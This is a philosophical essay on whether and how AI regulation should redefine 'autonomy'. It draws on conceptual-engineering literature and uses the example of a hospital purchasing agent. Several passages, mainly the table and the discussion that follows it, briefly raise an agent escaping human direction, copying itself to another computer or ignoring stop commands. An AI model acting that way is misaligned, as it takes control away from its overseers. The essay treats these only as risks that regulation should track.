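The evidence that the properties of AI systems rise and fall together is weak. Among the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade, those with higher efficacy never have lower goal complexity. But ChatGPT-3.5 has less autonomy than AlphaGo and higher grades for everything else. This comparison cannot settle the question, because it covers only four systems, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose and graded themselves. However, Anthropic's data on approvals and interruptions also shows that the properties do not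 always change together.

Even if an agent's freedom to act and the quality of its judgement were strongly correlated, a single measure would not be safe. A child's height is a fair guide to their weight, but doctors record both because they are looking for children who don't fit the pattern. The hospital has the same reason to record how freely its agent acts separately from how well it judges products. The agent is most dangerous when it has a lot of freedom and poor judgement, and an average of the two scores could look ordinary.

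A more serious problem with a longer list is its complexity. Zheng and colleagues warn that people may apply an overly complex framework inconsistently or ignore it, especially when the reviewers include lawyers and risk managers as well as engineers. Because capability limits permission, their two scales allow only 15 combinations. Six properties with three grades each would allow 729 (3⁶), too many for any regulator to write separate rules for each.

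A regulator wouldn't have to assess every property, because each rule could use only the properties it depended on. For instance, a requirement to approve unlisted products concerns delegated authority, so it doesn't need a capability grade. The full list would mainly help people who draft rules or investigate accidents check what they have left out. Someone would still have to collect the evidence, and a small clinic might reasonably prefer to use a single rough autonomy level rather than run six careful tests.

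Companies could also exploit a longer list of properties. A supplier might advertise a lower spending limit while giving its agent more freedom to choose products, and an inspector who checked only the limit would see an improvement. A combined score would not prevent this, because a good result on one property could offset a bad one on another. Separate minimum standards would work better, but a supplier could still divide a capable system into simple parts that each met them. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by rating the whole system. Each component of their drilling-data system is rated only C3, but the whole system is rated C4.

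Minimum standards also protect people only against problems that somebody thought to include. Suppose the agent placed a hundred times as many orders, 40,000 a month, and staff checked 2,000 of them. Every value in the table could stay the same. The six properties also omit how well staff can follow what the agent is doing. Bradshaw and colleagues consider it a serious problem when a machine is hard to follow, even if its freedom matches its abilities.

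New terms will cause arguments too. A manager might count an order as "checked" if somebody scrolled past it in a list, while an inspector might count it only if they opened it and compared the products. Chalmers recommends repeating the method in such cases. The manager and the inspector could stop saying "checked" and ask what the person had looked at. They should find that easier to agree on than whether the agent was autonomous.

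A single word helps people notice connections that they could miss with a list of separate terms. An engineer who reads that a drilling-data system and a purchasing agent both had problems with "autonomy" may learn something by comparing them, but might not make the comparison if one report was about delegated authority and the other about responsiveness to correction. General concepts are also linked to many others, which is one reason van de Poel doubts that anyone can redesign them in isolation. *Pluralist conceptual engineering* (2025) builds on Wittgenstein's ideas to offer a possible compromise, in which a word is associated with a family of concepts instead of a single one. Regulators could keep "autonomy" as the family name, for the title of a law or the index of an accident database, and use the more precise terms in the rules themselves.

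Debates about protecting people's autonomy from AI show how splitting the concept can help, and also why people might keep "autonomy" as the general term. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI made respect for human autonomy the first of its four ethical principles. Some guidelines that appeal to human autonomy warn against manipulation, while others call for people to keep control over AI systems. It helps to separate whether people's beliefs and wishes are their own from whether they have the freedom and opportunity to act on them. A video platform might gradually change what its users want, whereas a government that uses facial recognition might make people afraid to attend a protest. Limits on manipulative design would address the platform's influence but do little for people afraid to protest.

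Both of these concerns matter because people should be able to live their own lives, and that shared value is a good reason to keep a single word for them. The properties of a purchasing agent share no comparable value. Hospitals leave an agent unsupervised because it saves staff time, and set a spending limit because mistakes cost money. If regulators stopped grouping these properties under "autonomy", they would lose a convenient heading but apparently little else.

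## Leave the general concept alone

A regulator can require approval for products outside the hospital's approved list without deciding what "autonomy" means. Van de Poel's work suggests leaving the general concept of autonomy alone, because attempts to redesign generic concepts are likely to fail and could be objectionable even if they succeeded.

### Is autonomy a generic concept?

According to van de Poel, a concept is generic if it either applies in many contexts or serves many functions, and the difference between generic and specific concepts is a matter of degree. "Democratic control", for example, is more specific than "control" but more generic than "democratic electoral control".

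Control is van de Poel's main example of a generic concept. Engineers distinguish open-loop control, which only adjusts a system's inputs, from closed-loop control, which also uses the results to correct those inputs, as a thermostat does. Political theorists ask how far citizens control collective decisions, and moral philosophers ask how much control a person needs over an action to be responsible for it. A definition of control that suited thermostats would not help political theorists judge an election.

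Van de Poel mentions autonomy only as a concept related to control and does not list it among the generic concepts, but it meets both conditions. Doctors appeal to autonomy when a patient refuses treatment, regions demand it from national governments, and engineers design it into machines. Its functions vary just as much, from protecting adults against interference to describing how a machine runs.

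A reformer could object that nobody wants to redefine patients' autonomy, only the autonomy of AI systems. That concept is narrower but still fairly generic, since AI rules alone use it for at least four purposes. An autonomy level used only to determine how many of a hospital agent's orders needed approval would be specific. Van de Poel's arguments therefore count strongly against one official meaning for all AI rules, but hardly at all against a scale made for a single rule.

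### Four obstacles to redesign

Van de Poel gives four reasons why generic concepts are hard to redesign. One is that they have no single function by which to judge a new version. In AI regulation, for example, no single definition of autonomy could work well both for setting the scope of a law and for naming a danger. The first use calls for a definition that should be broad, so that companies cannot easily escape the law, while the second calls for one narrow enough to pick out the few models that pose the danger.

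Generic concepts are also tied to many others. The designer of a specific concept can treat the surrounding concepts as fixed, much as the designer of an appliance takes the power grid for granted. This doesn't work for autonomy, because ideas about consent, paternalism and responsibility depend on it. If everyone adopted the engineers' sense, in which autonomy means working without supervision, a confused patient whom nobody was watching would be autonomous, and a clear-headed patient in intensive care would not. Doctors would then need a new way to explain why the patient in intensive care may refuse surgery.

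Another obstacle is that nobody controls what a generic concept means. People often can't put such concepts fully into words, so a published definition may have little effect on the concepts. SAE's attempt to retire "autonomous" had limited success even though it involved only one industry.

The remaining obstacle is whether anyone has the authority to redefine autonomy. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed an account of liberty that eased its conflict with justice, and Bernard Williams objected that this suppressed a real political disagreement. The same objection applies to redefining autonomy. People who disagree about whether the state may stop adults from harming themselves often disagree about what respect for autonomy requires, so a committee that defined the word for everyone would be taking sides in that dispute.

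Van de Poel doesn't claim that any one of these reasons is decisive, but it is hard to avoid all of them at once. For example, a government powerful enough to impose a new meaning on everyone would solve the practical problem but make the problem of authority worse.

Generic concepts still change, and van de Poel thinks people can influence them indirectly. A generic concept is like a transport system, which already exists and has no single designer. An engineer can intervene in it, but can't design it like a car. The philosopher Sally Haslanger's definition of "woman", which refers to social oppression, failed as an attempt to change everyday speech. Van de Poel thinks it makes more sense as a political intervention that prompts people to notice injustice. Smith, Eder and Ives's campaign against calling machines autonomous could succeed in the same way. Even if engineers kept using the word,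 the campaign might remind them that somebody designed the machine.

### What doctors did about death

Van de Poel's best example of solving a problem without redesigning a generic concept comes from medicine. The mechanical ventilator, invented in the 1950s, let doctors keep a patient's heart beating with no brain activity. It was unclear whether such patients were alive, but doctors had to decide how to treat them, and most people considered it immoral, as well as illegal, to take organs for transplant from someone still alive. In 1957 anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII, who referred the question back to the medical profession.

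In 1968 a Harvard committee introduced the concept of brain death for comatose patients. On van de Poel's reading, the committee left the general concepts of life and death alone and told doctors what they were permitted to do when a coma was irreversible. Doctors quickly adopted the new concept. People were much less enthusiastic when they took the report as a new definition of death itself.

Marchiori and Scharp, two other philosophers, think that solving the problem did involve changing the meaning of "death". Van de Poel replies that any such change was unintended and affected only the medical concept. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that the medical concept was so separate from the general one. As long as people thought it wrong to take organs from the living, a diagnosis of brain death could permit transplants only if brain-dead patients counted as dead. The committee therefore relied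 on the general concept, even if it did not define it.

For AI agents, a regulator could likewise start from a decision that somebody has to make. It might define an "unreviewed substitution" as an order that replaces the product a ward requested with another, without approval from anyone qualified to compare the two. A rule could then ban unreviewed substitutions for anything staff use on patients. This concept has one function and affects few other concepts, and a health regulator would have clear authority to define it. Unlike "brain death", which contains the general word "death", it doesn't contain the word "autonomy", so it doesn't suggest that the agent is responsible for its choices. Meaningful human control is a broader concept of the same kind.

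The comparison with medicine is limited because brain death concerned one profession and one kind of patient, whereas AI agents do work as varied as buying gloves, writing software and answering customers' complaints. Regulators would need many specific concepts, and an agent that caused harm in an unexpected way might fall outside all of them. People would then need a general word to discuss the problem, and van de Poel counts the flexibility of generic concepts among the reasons to keep them.

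### Do new meanings take hold?

Some of the philosophical debate about changing concepts concerns what meaning is. Regulators have the simpler problem of getting people to adopt the new concept. Henne calls this the "practical implementation challenge," and experiments can help with it.

Fischer (2020), in *Conceptual control*, asks whether people who know a word's new sense can reason with it properly. Words automatically bring typical features to mind. "Tomato" suggests something red, and "sees" suggests that the thing seen is in front of the viewer. To understand a less common sense, people often start with the most common one and suppress whatever doesn't apply. Fischer argues that they cannot do this completely when three conditions hold:

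- One sense of the word is much more prominent than the others.
- People rely on its typical features to understand the less common sense.
- Some of its closely linked features apply in the new context, but others do not.

Fischer and Engelhardt tested this with the verb "see". In one experiment, 38 psychology students, all native English speakers, heard sentences such as "Joe sees the problems that lie ahead" and "Jack sees the problems he left behind". An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort, and the students rated each sentence's plausibility from 1 to 5. "Sees" here means "knows about", so it implies nothing about where the problems are. Another 23 students had already shown they understood this. They were very confident that a car someone sees is typically in front of that person (4.7 out of 5), but not that issues someone sees are typically in front of them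 (1.6).

Even so, the students' pupils widened after the sentences about problems left behind, and the students found those sentences less plausible than the ones about problems ahead. When the sentences used "is aware of" instead of "sees", the ratings did not differ. Given plain paraphrases, people instead found it more plausible that someone would know about past problems than future ones. An inference that people reject when they think about it can apparently still affect their judgement.

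Fischer argues that announcing a special sense of a word doesn't prevent this. The philosopher A. J. Ayer explained that Macbeth "sees" a dagger only in a sense that doesn't require a dagger to be there. Ayer then concluded that Macbeth must be seeing something non-physical. Fischer thinks Ayer had slipped back into the ordinary sense of "see" just after explaining the special one.

These experiments use an established sense of "see", so they don't directly test a newly invented meaning. "Zombie" is a closer case, because Chalmers gave it a special sense in philosophy, using it to mean a creature physically identical to a human being but without consciousness. Fischer and Sytsma (2021) found in *Zombie intuitions* that people's judgements about whether such a creature is conceivable depended on whether the description called it a "zombie" or a "duplicate". Most participants did not initially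 find the creature conceivable when it was called a "duplicate", according to Liu's summary of the findings in *All is Dark Inside* (2022).

Chalmers (2022) replied that this was unsurprising, because the "zombie" version signalled the absence of consciousness about five times and the "duplicate" version only once. This is a good objection to treating the result as evidence of a hidden bias, but it is less reassuring for a regulator. Both versions described the creature as "dark inside", so a vivid word can evidently affect readers even when the explicit description stays the same.

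A redefined "autonomous" would probably meet at least one of Fischer's conditions. The purchasing agent acts without step-by-step instructions, as an autonomous person does, but it doesn't choose its purpose or answer for its mistakes. It is less clear whether the human sense is prominent enough to cause trouble. Researchers have found the effect for words whose main sense accounted for at least two thirds of uses. A regulator could sample a thousand sentences containing "autonomous" and count how many describe people, regions or machines. The most prominent sense might differ between an engineer who works on autonomous vehicles and a nurse who learned the word in a course on patients' rights.

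Fischer recommends choosing a word whose ordinary meaning needs additions rather than subtractions. A rule could build on "unsupervised" by specifying who must look at an order and when. Readers would have to subtract self-government from "autonomous" to understand it correctly. Widespread use might eventually make this easier. For example, "homophobic" still briefly brings to mind a mental health condition, as "claustrophobic" does, but early findings suggest that this no longer affects people's further judgements.

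In *Conceptual Revision in Action*, Landes and Reuter (2025) tried to change people's concepts directly. They recruited 1,091 people online, mostly in the UK, and gave 730 of them a short explanation of why Pluto is not a planet or why birds are dinosaurs. Some explanations were about 200 words of text, and others were longer and had pictures. Between about 90 minutes and three days later, participants could take what looked like an unrelated survey. The researchers posted it from a different account and added decoy questions to keep people from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers then compared 548 people who had read an explanation with 361 who had not.

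When people sorted examples into categories, those who had read the explanations were clearly less likely to class Pluto as a planet and more likely to class a seagull as a dinosaur. People also completed sentences such as "Pluto is ..." and listed three characteristics, which tested what came to mind without prompting. On these two tasks, the share of people who called Pluto a planet was around 20 percentage points lower among readers. The share who called dinosaurs extinct did not change significantly.

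Previous exposure may explain some of the difference. In a follow-up survey of 180 people, 49 per cent of those asked agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, but only 16 per cent of those asked agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. Even the Pluto figure is modest, given that astronomers had changed the definition 18 years earlier. Astronomers also had advantages that a regulator redefining autonomy would lack, including scientific prestige and broad agreement among experts.

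Landes and Reuter studied only two scientific concepts over a few days, and they acknowledge that the sorting task may have measured factual beliefs instead of concepts. Their results still suggest that inspectors could learn to place agents on an official autonomy scale after a short course. Relying on the new meaning in a warning to a nurse would be riskier, because the nurse would have no reason to stop and recall the definition.

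### Who gets to decide?

People also need a reason to accept a new definition. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, argues that greater precision generally gives them one only where they already want precision. An auditor might welcome an exact scale of autonomy from 1 to 5, but a patient who values autonomy as the freedom to refuse treatment has no reason to give up that idea just because the scale is more exact.

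Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, go further and argue that democracies should keep it difficult to change people's concepts. A state could make it much easier by centralising authority over concepts and enforcing their use. But even if the first people to hold that power used it well, their successors might abuse it. Queloz and Bieber take this argument from the political theorist Judith Shklar, who wanted liberal societies to limit power because the powerful have abused it in the past.

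Their other argument is about consent. Democratic governments need the consent of the people they govern, but a government that controlled the concept of legitimacy could define it so that its own actions always counted as legitimate. Consent would then no longer restrain it. Similarly, if a government taught everyone that autonomy meant choosing among the permitted options, people would find it harder to object that the government permitted too few.

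No current proposal for AI rules would give anyone such sweeping power. Queloz and Bieber also present their arguments as reasons to weigh against others, not as an absolute ban. Their arguments apply much more strongly to a campaign to change how everyone thinks about autonomy than to a definition in one law.

Critics can also accuse conceptual engineers of paternalism for deciding how other people should think, supposedly for those people's benefit. The charge is especially awkward for anyone redesigning autonomy, since respecting autonomy includes letting people make up their own minds. Landes and Reuter tried to avoid the problem by testing only changes that experts support and by openly giving participants the reasons. Openness helps because people can reject the reasons, but it would not excuse a regulator who told patients that their older use of the word was a mistake.

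Queloz and Bieber point out that the most effective influence on concepts often goes unnoticed. They cite Victor Klemperer, who documented the language of Nazi Germany. For twelve years, propaganda increasingly reserved "heroism" for military bravery, and young people absorbed the idea without needing a definition. Advertisers also rely on repetition, though with far lower stakes. A software supplier can influence what "autonomous" means by putting the word on enough products, even without a seat on a standards committee.

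Companies may also try to shape formal definitions. *Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem* argues generally that people can have incentives to obstruct conceptual engineers, who should plan for this. A supplier of AI agents might want to advertise a high autonomy level but report a low one on compliance forms. If a law imposed duties on "autonomous" systems, the supplier could argue that the word covers only systems that nobody can interrupt, which would exempt almost any product with a stop button. Regulators still need help from industry, because a supplier's engineers often know better than officials what an agent can do.

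Companies have less to gain from any one definition when concepts are specific, but specific concepts also attract less scrutiny. Journalists might report on a dispute over what counts as autonomous AI, but they would probably ignore one over the meaning of "unreviewed substitution" in a hospital purchasing standard.

### Definitions for a limited setting

Supporters of a scale can answer many of these objections by pointing out that statutes and technical standards often give familiar words special meanings that apply only within them. Van de Poel allows that the same word can name both a generic concept and a specific one, as "death" does in everyday life and in medicine. A hospital standard could define autonomy levels for software without changing what doctors mean by a patient's autonomy.

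Queloz and Bieber also accept some control over concepts in law and medicine, where people need to coordinate. The World Health Organization, for example, regularly revises its classification of diseases so that doctors, lawyers and insurers can use the same terms. Queloz and Bieber want such control to apply only in a limited domain, its holders to be open about what they are changing, and others to be able to hold them accountable. A definition in the EU's AI Act meets these conditions fairly well, because it applies to one law, anyone can read it, and legislators can amend it. A private standards body is harder for the public to hold accountable.

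So van de Poel's arguments allow for a scale, as long as nobody expects it to change how people speak elsewhere. Fischer's experiments are a reason to give the scale another name.

Leaving "autonomy" alone has drawbacks too. Its meaning can keep drifting, and a hospital manager can keep arguing that an autonomous agent answers for its own decisions. Queloz and Bieber consider a similar objection, that making concepts hard to change protects harmful ones already in use. They reply that the people who benefit from those concepts are often powerful, and would probably gain control of any new power to change them. This is a good reason not to create such a power, but people can still criticise the manager's argument in public.

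Van de Poel accepts that some changes could disrupt basic categories too deeply to be handled by adding specific concepts. A machine that determined its own goals, which Totschnig thinks is possible, might cause such a disruption by making people ask whether it was still just equipment, but the hospital's purchasing agent gives them no reason to ask this.

For agents like that one, changing what people see at work might do more than changing a definition. Fischer notes that a word's associations slowly change to match what people observe. The ordering screen could show the name of the manager who set the agent's limits beside each of its orders. After a few thousand orders, staff might find it harder to think of the agent as acting entirely on its own.

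## Whether a redesigned concept changes the subject

Suppose the patient's family asks whether the hospital's purchasing agent was out of control on the night it bought the wrong product, and an inspector replies that it was operating at Level 4. The reply may be accurate, but the family may still feel that nobody has answered their question. Strawson made a similar complaint about Carnap's method of replacing inexact concepts with exact ones. Philosophers still disagree about when a new concept improves a discussion and when it changes the subject.

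### What Strawson objected to

Strawson compared Carnap's method to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Koch reconstructs the argument behind the comparison roughly as follows:

1. Typical philosophical problems are about concepts that people use outside science.
2. Replacing these concepts with more exact ones does nothing to illuminate them.
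3. Therefore, replacing concepts cannot solve typical philosophical problems.

The first premise depends on what philosophy is for. Strawson thought philosophers should work like grammarians, who describe rules that speakers already follow without thinking about them. Carnap treated concepts as tools and wanted philosophers to build better ones. Thomasson observes that Strawson's kind of project has been more central in the history of philosophy. But it is a poor model for legislation, because a legislator who defines a word for a statute is building a tool and doesn't have to describe how everyone else uses the word.

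Part of Strawson's objection still applies to legislators. Pinder (2018) argues in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* that most accounts of the objection leave out its details. Strawson accepted exact concepts in science, but he thought they could not replace the everyday concepts people use to plead in court or judge someone's character. Everyday concepts produce puzzles in which every step of an argument looks sound but the conclusion is unacceptable. Strawson held that to solve such a puzzle, a philosopher has to find the mistake and explain why the argument looked convincing.

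The hospital manager's argument that an autonomous agent answers for its own decisions is the kind of puzzle Strawson had in mind. Rating the agent's autonomy on a scale wouldn't refute the argument. Banning the word would stop the manager from stating the argument in those terms, but wouldn't explain why anyone believed it. Splitting the concept meets both of Strawson's requirements, because it shows that the argument switches between two meanings and explains that people missed the switch because one word covered both. Someone who shares Strawson's worry therefore has a good reason to prefer the split, even though it introduces the most new vocabulary.

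### How much revision is too much?

Haslanger, who proposed new definitions of race and gender terms in 2000, worried that people who revise concepts might answer questions nobody had asked. In a 2018 book, Herman Cappelen asked how much revision is too much. Koch points out that Strawson had a different worry. He thought every replacement missed the point, which was to understand the concept people already had. Haslanger and Cappelen assume that only some revisions change the subject, and they want to know where the limit is. On their view, a topic must be broader than a concept, since an old concept and its successor can share a topic.

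To tell whether a redesigned concept of autonomy changes the subject, we need to know what people were asking with the original one. Someone who asks whether an AI agent is autonomous often wants to know who is in charge of it, who is responsible for any harm it does, or whether it could escape our control. Each proposal treats these questions differently.

| Original question | Autonomy as a scale | "Automated" instead of "autonomous" | Six separate properties |
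|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge? | Altered: describes how involved the user is | Altered: suggests that people are in charge, without saying who | Altered: records what the agent may do unasked and how often anyone checks |
| Who answers for harm? | Dropped, unless a law attaches duties to the levels | Answered in part: some person does, and not the machine | Dropped, though the records would help an investigator |
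| Could it escape our direction? | Answered in part by scales of capability, mostly dropped by scales of the user's role | Dropped | Still answered, through tests of capability, responsiveness to correction and self-legislation |

All three proposals change the question of who is in charge in much the same way. The answer should be a person, but the proposals describe a machine or a working arrangement. The hospital could know that its agent was at Level 4, that purchasing was automated, and that staff left 95 per cent of orders unchecked, and still not know who was in charge that night. Feng and colleagues' scale comes closest to identifying who is in charge because it gives the user a role at each level, but their "user" can be another AI.

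The proposals differ most in how they treat escape. Feng and colleagues require an off switch at Level 5, but an agent's level does not show whether it obeys the switch. A scale of capability would at least identify agents that could copy themselves to another computer. Calling an agent "automated" discourages people from considering escape, since few associate that risk with automated machines such as car washes. Of the three proposals, only the split directly distinguishes agents that stop when told to from those that don't.

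### Can people still report what others said?

Cappelen thinks a word can change its meaning and keep its topic. His evidence is how people report what others say. Suppose one person says "Serena is strong", comparing her with other tennis players, and another says it comparing her with celebrities. A third person can correctly report that both said Serena is strong, although "strong" had a different meaning each time. As Koch explains, Cappelen also holds that people today can use "salad" to report what someone said about salad in the eighteenth century, even though the word now covers different things. On this view, a revised word keeps its topic as long as people can use it to report what earlier speakers said.

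A scale of autonomy passes this test easily. If a nurse says the purchasing agent is autonomous and an inspector who has adopted the scale agrees, a journalist can report that both called it autonomous. "Automated" does worse, because the nurse may have meant that the agent makes its own choices, so the journalist could not safely report that the nurse called it automated. With the six properties, the journalist would have to ask the nurse which one they meant.

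However, the scale passes only because it keeps the word. The nurse might have meant that nobody needs to watch the agent, while the inspector meant that it was at Level 4, where somebody is supposed to approve important orders. Reporting that they said the same thing would hide the disagreement that matters most to a patient. A journalist who had to ask the nurse a follow-up question would learn more.

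Belleri (2021) gives a more serious example of the same problem in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*. A United Nations convention defines torture roughly as inflicting severe suffering to obtain information or to punish. A 2002 memo from the US Department of Justice reserved the word for pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. If a prisoner's treatment caused organ failure, a document using either definition would describe the prisoner as tortured. The two documents would say the same thing in one sense, but a journalist could reasonably insist that they did not, because they would have contradicted each other if the prisoner's organs had not failed. Belleri concludes that judgements about whether two people said the same thing are too unstable to settle whether a topic has changed.

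Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, accepts that Cappelen's answer works against critics who rely on ordinary judgements about who said the same thing. But critics can make the objection on theoretical grounds instead. If someone asks about one kind of thing and is told about another, their question has not been answered, even if it sounds natural to use the same word to report what both speakers said. The patient's family could agree that everyone in the building was talking about "autonomy" and still object that they were told about approvals when they had asked about control.

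Cappelen's test would also rule out revisions that seem worthwhile. Koch's example is the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny. People usually think of misogyny as individuals' hatred of women. Manne proposes using the word for hostile social forces that police and enforce a patriarchal order. The two are so different that nobody could fairly report someone who used the word in its usual sense as talking about Manne's subject. But if Manne has picked out the phenomenon that people most need to think about, failing Cappelen's test is a weak reason to reject her proposal.

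One might instead argue that people are still discussing the same subject if they are talking about the same thing in the world, even when their beliefs about it change. In the seventeenth century people counted whales as fish. When they stopped, they seem to have learned something about fish rather than just changed the subject. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer extends this idea to social concepts such as marriage. It applies to only some parts of the concept of autonomy. A team can discover that an agent ignores stop commands, whatever anyone believed before. But a committee chose the line between Level 3 and Level 4, so nobody could discover that it belongs somewhere else.

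### Keeping the job while changing the meaning

Haslanger and others tie a concept's topic to its function. The concept of a family now covers many households it once excluded. Haslanger argues that it is still the same concept because it still helps people keep track of how domestic life is organised, including who raises the children and who inherits. Prinzing (2018), in *The Revisionist's Rubric*, argues that the objection about changing the subject fails if the original concept persists through the change, and counts a concept's function as essential to it. Queloz agrees that attention to function eases this worry.

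For regulation, function is a better test of whether the subject has changed than reports are, because regulators usually want a concept to serve a purpose. If the function of "autonomous" is to indicate how much attention a machine needs, a scale of the user's role keeps the topic and probably improves on the old word. The split also keeps that function, since operational independence concerns how often people are involved. "Automated" serves it poorly because it indicates only that a machine does the work, and a hospital's automated ordering might need constant attention or hardly any.

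Belleri objects that people can describe a function broadly or narrowly, and that this choice often decides whether the function has changed. For most of the twentieth century, the legal and social system that organised domestic life in the West centred on marriage between a man and a woman. The concept of a family has changed its function only if the description includes that system. People can describe the function of "autonomous" just as flexibly. Engineers may have used the word to tell an operator how much attention the machine in front of them needed. An AI purchasing agent that places 400 orders a month has no operator in front of it, so on this narrow description a scale for AI agents gives the concept a new function.

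Koch objects that some functions of a concept aren't worth preserving. A concept may have spread because it helped some people oppress others, and whoever redesigns it should remove that function. If companies call software "autonomous" partly to make it seem responsible for its own mistakes, a redesign that kept this function would be worse than one that removed it. Defenders of the functional view mostly accept this point. Koch quotes Prinzing as saying that a change of subject is sometimes exactly what people need, and Thomasson as saying that deciding which functions a concept should serve in future is a crucial step.

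This counts in favour of "automated", whose supporters want to avoid implying that a machine is responsible for what it does. But "automated" also loses the warning that a system may do something nobody planned, and hardly anyone has argued for dropping that warning.

### Does it matter whether the topic changes?

Koch thinks conceptual engineers should stop asking whether a topic survives. The question of when revision goes too far combines three others:

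- When does changing the concept stop being justified?
- When does a revised concept become a new one?
- When should people stop using the old word?

Koch thinks that whether a redesigned concept is new or a revision of the old one has no bearing on what anyone should do. Koch imagines two philosophers who persuade almost everyone that a person's beliefs should include information stored on devices the person can easily consult. A third philosopher then convinces everyone that this is a new concept. The reasons for adopting it would be as good as before. Likewise, if hospitals adopted a scale of autonomy and harmful orders became rarer, learning that "autonomy" now named a different concept would give them no reason to abandon the scale.

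The other two questions matter, but Koch thinks there is no fixed test for either. Whether a change is justified depends on what people want the concept for. The choice of word depends on considerations that can conflict, including the risk of confusion, the word's associations and whether keeping it would draw attention to a neglected problem. Manne may do well to keep "misogyny" because the word makes people care, but the associations of "autonomous" are less useful to a regulator.

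This seems right about whether a new concept deserves adoption. But in Koch's story a great majority adopts the new concept, which removes most of the practical trouble. In a hospital, the inspector may have learned the new meaning while the night nurse has not, and a contract may use the old one. This confusion may well be a regulator's largest consideration in choosing a word, because it affects people who took no part in the redesign.

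Belleri's first paper proposes managing this problem by distinguishing two kinds of inquiry. In a conservative inquiry, the meanings of the important words have to stay fixed. A scientist who wants to know how many fish live in a lake needs the current meaning of "fish". In a progressive inquiry, people are willing to change a meaning to reach a better answer. Belleri reads the debate about Pluto as progressive, because astronomers asked what a planet was while being ready to revise the definition. Belleri suggests making this willingness explicit, for instance by asking "Is the agent autonomous, where the meaning of 'autonomous' is open to revision?" and stating any change of meaning in the answer.

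A public consultation on AI rules is a progressive inquiry, in which participants expect definitions to change. An investigation into one patient's injury is mostly conservative, because the family wants to know what happened under the rules and promises in force at the time. An investigator who changed the meaning of "autonomous" halfway through would be avoiding the family's question. Much of the dispute over changing the subject might disappear if people said which kind of inquiry they were conducting.

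A progressive inquiry can still lose its original question. Belleri holds that it stays a single inquiry as long as people are trying to answer the question they started with, but admits that only the details of a case can settle whether the question is still the same. Sometimes people should drop a question. Once chemists had established that phlogiston does not exist, it no longer made sense to ask whether it was toxic. Switching from "autonomous" to "automated" would drop the question of whether an agent could escape our direction, but without a similar justification, because nobody has shown that AI agents always stay under direction.

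Belleri's later paper *'You're changing the subject'* argues that the objection, as critics usually state it, is unfair. If two people call some leaves green, but one means olive green and the other laurel green, they share a subject loosely speaking but not strictly speaking. Both descriptions are legitimate. A defender of a redesign can therefore always find a loose subject that it preserved, while a critic can always find a strict one that it changed. The inspector could say that everyone was discussing how independently the agent worked, and the family could reply that they were discussing control. Belleri thinks the critic should say in advance which sense is at issue. The two sides may still never agree on which sense matters, but they would at least know what they disagreed about. The objection then survives only as a practical warning about misunderstandings and unanswered questions.

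*Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond* (McPherson and Plunkett 2021) distinguishes three kinds of continuity behind concerns about changing the subject. Communicative continuity means that people still understand one another, avoid merely verbal disputes and can report what others said. Representational continuity means that a word still covers roughly the same things, or at least lets people talk about what mattered to them before. Inferential continuity means that people still draw the same conclusions from the word. All three are matters of degree, and McPherson and Plunkett propose that how much each one counts should depend on the interests of the people in the conversation.

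The three proposals preserve different kinds of continuity. Treating autonomy as a scale lets people keep using the familiar word, but it also encourages them to keep drawing familiar conclusions, including that nobody needs to watch an autonomous system. Replacing the word with "automated" discourages that conclusion less than supporters hope, since people may not watch automated systems either. It does make people less likely to conclude that a system answers for what it did because it acted autonomously. Splitting the concept causes the most trouble in conversation, at least until people learn the terms, but it is the best way to let them keep discussing what mattered before.

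McPherson and Plunkett also consider a bad actor who wants to preserve harmful inferences and insists that any change to them would change the topic. A supplier might similarly argue that a new definition of "autonomous" was illegitimate unless it still implied that autonomous systems were responsible for their own actions. McPherson and Plunkett reply that continuity is only one consideration among several, and that a good proposal may break it deliberately. For example, a community that reclaims a slur may want to discard as much of its old meaning as possible.

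*The Old Problem Problem* (2026) describes a stronger worry, that someone who redesigns a concept without changing the subject has still not solved the original problem. The paper offers a reply on behalf of conceptual engineering, but regulators should take the worry seriously. Suppose everyone agreed that the hospital's scale measured autonomy in the sense they had always meant, and that the agent was at Level 4. The patient would still have received an unsuitable product, and the hospital would still need somebody to compare the substitute with the original before it went out. The same worry applies to the split. It can reveal that nobody decided whether the agent could buy unapproved products, but somebody still has to make that decision.

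### When a law redefines a word

Continuity is also a practical problem for legislators. When a statute gives a word a new meaning, earlier court decisions, existing contracts and the public's expectations may be based on the old one. Confining a definition to one statute, as the EU's AI Act does, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

US disability law shows what can happen to earlier cases when a legislature redefines a term. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled in *Sutton v. United Air Lines* that judges should take account of any treatment or aids a person used when deciding whether that person had a disability. Someone whose medication worked well might therefore not count as disabled. In 2008 Congress passed an amendment that kept the word "disability", rejected the *Sutton* ruling by name, and told judges to ignore the benefits of most treatments and aids. Appeals courts held that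 the change did not cover what employers had done before it took effect on 1 January 2009. Earlier decisions on separate issues, such as what adjustments an employer has to make, remained useful.

For some time, two workers with the same condition could get different answers depending on when their employers dismissed them. A judge needed the date of the dismissal and a statement of which rulings Congress had rejected, and the amending law supplied most of that. Knowing whether "disability" still had the same topic would not have helped the judge.

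A law on AI agents could run into similar difficulties. A court might rule that a system with a stop button can still be "autonomous", and legislators might later define autonomy by five levels without mentioning the ruling. A supplier would then argue that the ruling was obsolete, and the patient's lawyer would argue that it still applied. Officials could make this worse by publishing the levels as guidance instead of amending the law. McPherson and Plunkett suggest that perhaps only authorised legislators have the standing to change the meaning of certain legal terms, and a court might well treat guidance only as advice on what the word already meant.

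A new word would avoid the old cases but might bring in others. EU data protection law already restricts some decisions about people that rely solely on "automated processing", and courts have ruled on what that covers. If a purchasing law also used "automated", lawyers would try to apply those rulings, even though they concern decisions about people, not orders for supplies. "Delegated authority" would remind lawyers of the rules on when a human agent's acts bind an employer or client. Less familiar terms, such as "goal latitude", have almost no case law, so courts would avoid misleading precedents, but hospitals would have to wait years for reliable ones.

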